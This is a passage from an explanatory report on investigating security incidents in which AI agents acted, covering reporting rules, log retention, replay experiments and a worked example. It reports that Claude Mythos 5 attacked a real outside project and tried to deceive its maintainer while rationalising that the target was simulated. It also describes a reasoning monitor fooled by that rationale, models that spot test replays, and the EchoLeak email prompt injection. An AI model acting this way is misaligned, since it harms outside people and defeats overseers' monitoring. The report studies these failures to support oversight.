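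NIS2 could matter sooner, because it applies whether or not a company uses AI. Its definition of an incident includes a loss of availability, so an outage caused by the company's own defences can count. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under rules from 2024, a complete outage of a cloud service is significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes. If the company provided such a service and the isolation took all of it offline for 40 minutes, the outage would be significant.

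The final report must give the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. The company could do this without discovering the agent's reasons. For example, if the agent isolated a server during a backup, and tests confirmed that adding the backup schedule to its input would have changed the action, the company might report the missing schedule as the cause.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3, 2025). It recommends that organisations establish what happened and the root cause, record what investigators do, and preserve the integrity and origin of their evidence. Where a language-model agent investigates, it makes sense to record its queries and actions too, though the guidance does not call for an agent's reasons.

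None of these rules specifically requires the company to keep a copy of the neural network that was running at 2:14. Without that copy, nobody could replay the agent's decision or examine its activations, even with complete logs.

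## Reviewing a security incident in which an agent acted

Besides the saved network, a company has to keep whatever else its review of an incident requires. The review of the database outage must answer six questions.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Logs from the network, the server and the agent, all on the same clock |
| What did the agent observe? | The exact input that reached its network, and the output of any tools it used |
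| Why did it choose this action? | Replays with one thing changed, logged values or activations, and any written reasoning that survives checking |
| Would it do so again? | Repeated runs of the same policy on the same input and on similar ones |
| Was the action justified? | What the company and the agent could have known at 2:14, and the written response rules |
| Who answers for it? | Records of who granted permissions, approved changes and accepted the agent for service |

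The reviewer needs to establish what the agent observed before explaining its choice, because an explanation based on the wrong observations will describe a different decision from the one the agent made.

### Causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back to supervision and management. They sort the causes of an agent's incident into three classes. System factors come from how people built the agent, including its training data, its learning method and the software around it. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes its inputs, understands them, decides what to do or carries out its decision. System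 and contextual factors help cause these errors, which come last in the chain.

In the database incident, the backup's alerts are a contextual factor, and the lack of noisy backups in the training simulator is a system factor. The cognitive error is harder to identify. The agent failed at understanding if it mistook the backup for a theft, or at deciding if it isolated the server to quieten the alerts. Ezell and colleagues sensibly apply these terms only to flaws that show in an agent's behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. But here both errors lead to the same behaviour, so the reviewer can't tell which one occurred until someone has tested the agent on other cases.

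Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record and mark which classes of cause each can help identify. Only five can help identify cognitive errors: written reasoning, the agent's responses and actions, details such as timestamps, the system's settings, and access to the model itself. The defence agent writes no reasoning, and the settings and model access are useful mainly for reconstructing the incident. A reviewer would therefore learn about this agent's errors largely by running it again, which requires more than a list of its actions.

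| Record | What the reviewer needs it for |
|---|---|
| Exact observation, after all processing | Giving the agent the same input again |
| Policy version, and the code that prepares its input | Running the agent that was on duty, not its successor |
| Probability of each action | Distinguishing a strong preference from an unlikely draw |
| Random seed | Repeating the draw |
| Permissions in force | Finding out what else the agent could have done, and who allowed it |
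| Tool outputs | Distinguishing a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information |
| Written reasoning, if there is any | Finding hypotheses to test |

Records for an agent like this one take up little storage. If it reads 500 numbers a minute, at 4 bytes each, its observations take up about 3 megabytes a day. A language-model agent's transcripts are larger and may contain passwords or personal data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers activity logs, identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to oversee agents, and notes that more informative measures can be more intrusive.

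Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies put redacted logs in incident reports and give investigators the complete logs on request. They also suggest storing complete logs for a default period, and for longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days would be enough for the database outage, which staff noticed at once, but might not be enough for an alert that an agent wrongly dismissed, because months can pass before anyone finds the intruder.

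In a case study, Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could identify the malicious email and the filters that failed to stop it from public information. But without further records, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

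### Working through the database incident

Suppose the company kept every record in the table except written reasoning, which its agent never produced. The incident and the details below are invented. The agent had been in service for 41 nights before the outage, and a backup ran every night without the agent isolating the server. The reviewer therefore also has to explain why the agent isolated it on the 42nd.

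The log contains the 500 numbers that the agent received at 2:14, but doesn't show which of them the backup had affected. The engineers therefore rebuild the input from the raw records of traffic, logins and alerts. Their first attempt has an alert count of 0, but the count in the log is 19. Staff had closed the alerts in the morning, and the monitoring database shows only those still open. Once the engineers restore the alerts, all 500 numbers match, and the saved network gives isolation a probability of 0.90, as in the log.

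The reviewer now knows what the agent observed and that the backup schedule was not in its input. The agent strongly favoured isolating the server, so the outage did not result from an unlikely random draw. The reviewer doesn't yet know why the agent favoured isolation.

On the 41 earlier nights, the agent's probability of choosing isolation never rose above one in a million. The company's change log shows that on the afternoon before the outage, staff switched on a new rule that raises an alert for every large transfer outside office hours. The backup had set off no alerts before then. To separate the effect of the traffic from that of the alerts, the engineers mask each in turn, replacing it with values from an hour when no backup was running.

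| Transfer volume | Alert count | Probability of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 19 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary | 19 | 0.84 |
| As recorded | 0 | Less than 0.000001 |
| Ordinary | 0 | Less than 0.000001 |

The third row shows that the agent would almost certainly have waited if the alerts had been missing. That input is realistic, because the agent had met a large transfer without alerts on 41 nights. The second row suggests that the volume hardly mattered, but this is an inference, since the agent may never have met 19 large-transfer alerts without a large transfer.

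**Replaying the decision.** The engineers build a replica of the network as it was that night, including staff who reconnect the server after 40 minutes. They run it 200 times and make the agent wait at 2:14. In every run it isolates the server soon afterwards, usually at 2:15. When they prevent it from isolating the server until the transfer ends, the backup finishes and there is no outage. When they remove only the new rule's alerts, the agent never isolates the server.

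In the replica, the isolation was unnecessary, and the new alert rule was enough to cause it. Extending these findings to the real network is an inference that depends on how complete the company's records are. In the replays, the probability of isolation was 0.90 each minute, so the chance that the agent would leave a similar backup alone for even ten minutes the next night is one in ten billion. Staff need to switch off the rule or restrict the agent before the next backup, without waiting for the rest of the review.

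The agent may have been trying to remove an intruder or to lower the alert count. To test which, the engineers construct cases in which these aims call for different actions, and run the agent on each case 100 times.

| Constructed case | An agent that aims to remove intruders | An agent that aims to lower the alert count | Runs in which the agent isolated the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack with alerts | Isolates | Isolates | 98 |
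| Intruder who sets off no alerts | Isolates | Waits | 6 |
| Faulty alert rule, with no intruder | Waits | Isolates | 93 |

These results seem to suggest that the agent aimed to lower the alert count, but an agent that aimed to remove intruders and had learned to recognise them only by their alerts would produce the same results. The engineers therefore check whether the agent responded to the quiet intruder in some other way. In 71 of the 100 runs, it reset the password of the account the intruder was using, compared with 2 when an ordinary user took the intruder's place. Resetting the password couldn't lower the alert count, which was already zero, so lowering the count can't be the agent's only aim.

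Neither aim fits as the reviewer first described it. In the cases tested, alerts led the agent to isolate servers and unusual logins led it to reset passwords. The reviewer can record that pattern as established for those cases, but not whether a single aim explains it. The agent isn't permitted to switch off alert rules, so the engineers can't test whether it would silence an alert and leave the intruder alone. The reviewer also can't yet say whether the agent misunderstood the situation or made a bad decision, but the company can choose a repair that works in either case, such as a fixed check of the backup calendar before the agent isolates a critical server.

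**Judging the action.** The company's response rules allow an automated system to isolate a critical server if two independent sources point to an intruder and no scheduled work explains the activity. Otherwise, the system must ask the engineer on call. All 19 alerts came from one detection rule applied to one traffic log, and the calendar listed the backup. The isolation therefore met neither condition, and the reviewer can establish this without knowing the agent's aim.

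Whether the rules are good is a separate question. Asking an engineer might take ten minutes, long enough for a thief to finish copying the data. On the figures used in training, isolating the server is worthwhile only if the chance of a theft exceeds about 7%. In the old traffic records, the new alert rule would have fired on all 41 earlier nights, none of which involved a theft, but a standard statistical bound still allows a true theft rate of up to about 7%. The records therefore narrowly favour waiting, and only if those nights resemble the ones on which a thief might strike.

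**Assigning responsibility.** The agent received neither the calendar nor the response rules, so it could not follow them. According to the records, the engineers left the backup schedule out of the agent's input, a manager allowed the agent to isolate critical servers without approval, and staff switched on a new alert rule without testing how the agent would respond. Reviewers can establish who made each decision and what they knew. The company, and perhaps a court if customers lost money, should decide how much blame each person deserves.

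### A real inquiry into a model's stated reason

In July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to attack an outside software project and deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

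Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated character, so it may have attacked a real person because it mistook them for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replay.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task. They ran the continuation 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

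The attacks did not become rarer as the researchers added evidence about who the target was, as they should have if the simple explanation were right. After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task, but its behaviour stayed the same. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

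This is strong evidence that a mistake about the maintainer doesn't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run included a completed harmful action. Five of the six other models compared also often continued the attack after an edit that led them, when asked, to predict harm to a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

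They suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends partly on whether it would let the model finish its task. To support this, they compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. The most common one cited a file in the project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, but many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

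The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was in fact real. A model could reach that conclusion with good arguments, but would usually need bad ones to conclude otherwise. The comparison with less capable models is more useful because it makes lack of ability a less likely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training favoured reasoning that helps a model complete its tasks, but they say their evidence is indirect because they lack details of how the companies trained the models.

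Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The institute's higher figure doesn't conflict with this, because it comes from a test of continuing an attack rather than starting one. Both sets of replays suggest that the behaviour was not a rare accident of sampling.

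Anthropic had already changed its mind about a similar explanation. In July, it had said about its own incidents that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It had since shown copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from one incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning at about 1% of its steps.

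In another experiment, Anthropic researchers restarted the model near harmful actions and added a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when it took three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the further a model pursues a course of action, the more likely it is to continue. A reviewer who replays a decision from a short summary could miss this effect, because the summary leaves out most of the model's earlier steps.

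Written reasoning and answers to later questions depend on the model reporting accurately, while replays do not. Anthropic says that in practice it still trusts the model's own words most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them and because replay results are sensitive to how the test is set up. The institute's inquiry gives a reason to rely on those words less, at least for this model. The model's answers to direct questions became more accurate as the evidence grew, but they did not predict what it did next.

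To find out whether the behaviour would recur elsewhere, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1%. Several of those four were newer Claude models, so Anthropic may have fixed the problem, but the newer models also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

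### Why such inquiries may get harder

In May 2026, two months before the incident, the institute published *Loss of oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Motivated reasoning is one way this could happen. To test a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, Anthropic ran it on the transcript of the company's own most serious incident. The monitor missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and so nobody was at risk. A human reviewer who relied on the same text could make the same mistake.

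Models may also recognise a replay. In the simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay analysis. If such a model behaves differently in a replay, a reviewer can't tell whether it responded to the edited evidence or to signs that the situation was artificial.

This is much less of a problem with the original defence agent, because an input that matches the original in all 500 numbers contains nothing that could reveal the replay. The same is true for a language model's first step after an exact copy of the transcript. Differences that could reveal the replay begin with the first edit or simulated tool result, so a company that has saved the real tool outputs can delay them by reusing those outputs.

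A model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't show that it is. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

Large companies also have to find their incidents before they can review them. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the completeness of that search depends partly on another model's judgement.

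### Whether explanations improve reviewers' judgement

All of this assumes that explanations help people reach better conclusions. Researchers have tested that directly, though mostly with games. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people without expertise in AI into four groups and had them study an agent that plays a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw a reward decomposition drawn as bars, one saw both, and one saw neither. The researchers then scored how well each person understood the agent. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither.

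The study suggests that explanations can help, but that one popular kind used by itself may not help much. With about 31 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit from either kind alone. It also measured how well people could describe an agent, whereas a reviewer has to find the cause of a particular failure.

Many researchers instead ask people whether an explanation was satisfying or how well they think they understood it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such answers show only what people think of an explanation, not whether it works. They want researchers to measure whether it helps people do things such as find a fault in an agent or work with one more effectively. They don't reject questionnaires, which can show why people would refuse to use a tool that works.

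A later experiment by Towers and colleagues supports their concern. Participants saw explanations of agents that played Ms. Pac-Man and had to identify each agent's goal. Only one of four explanation methods raised participants' accuracy above chance, and participants were generally overconfident. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they said they understood the explanations, so a user satisfaction survey would not have exposed the problem. The company's reviewer has a similar task in choosing between two aims.

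Participants in Shefin and colleagues' study did well with an explanation that predicted the agent's individual actions poorly, but the questions were about a few risky situations. People who do well on those questions may not do as well in an unusual situation, such as a backup that sets off 19 alerts.

The average can also hide harm. In a hypothetical trial, engineers plant the cause of each of 100 simulated incidents, so they know the right answer. The explanation tool points to the real cause in 80 incidents and to a wrong one in 20.

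| | Causes found when the tool was right (80 incidents) | Causes found when the tool was wrong (20 incidents) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without the tool | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reviewers with the tool | 60 | 6 | 66 |

The tool raises the overall score by six points, but when it is wrong, it halves the number of causes that reviewers find. If it tends to be wrong about rare situations, it could make incident reviews worse while improving everyday work. The company could run a trial like this with its own staff and simulator. The trial would need to include incidents that mislead the tool, and to compare reviewers who have the tool with reviewers who spend the same time running replays.
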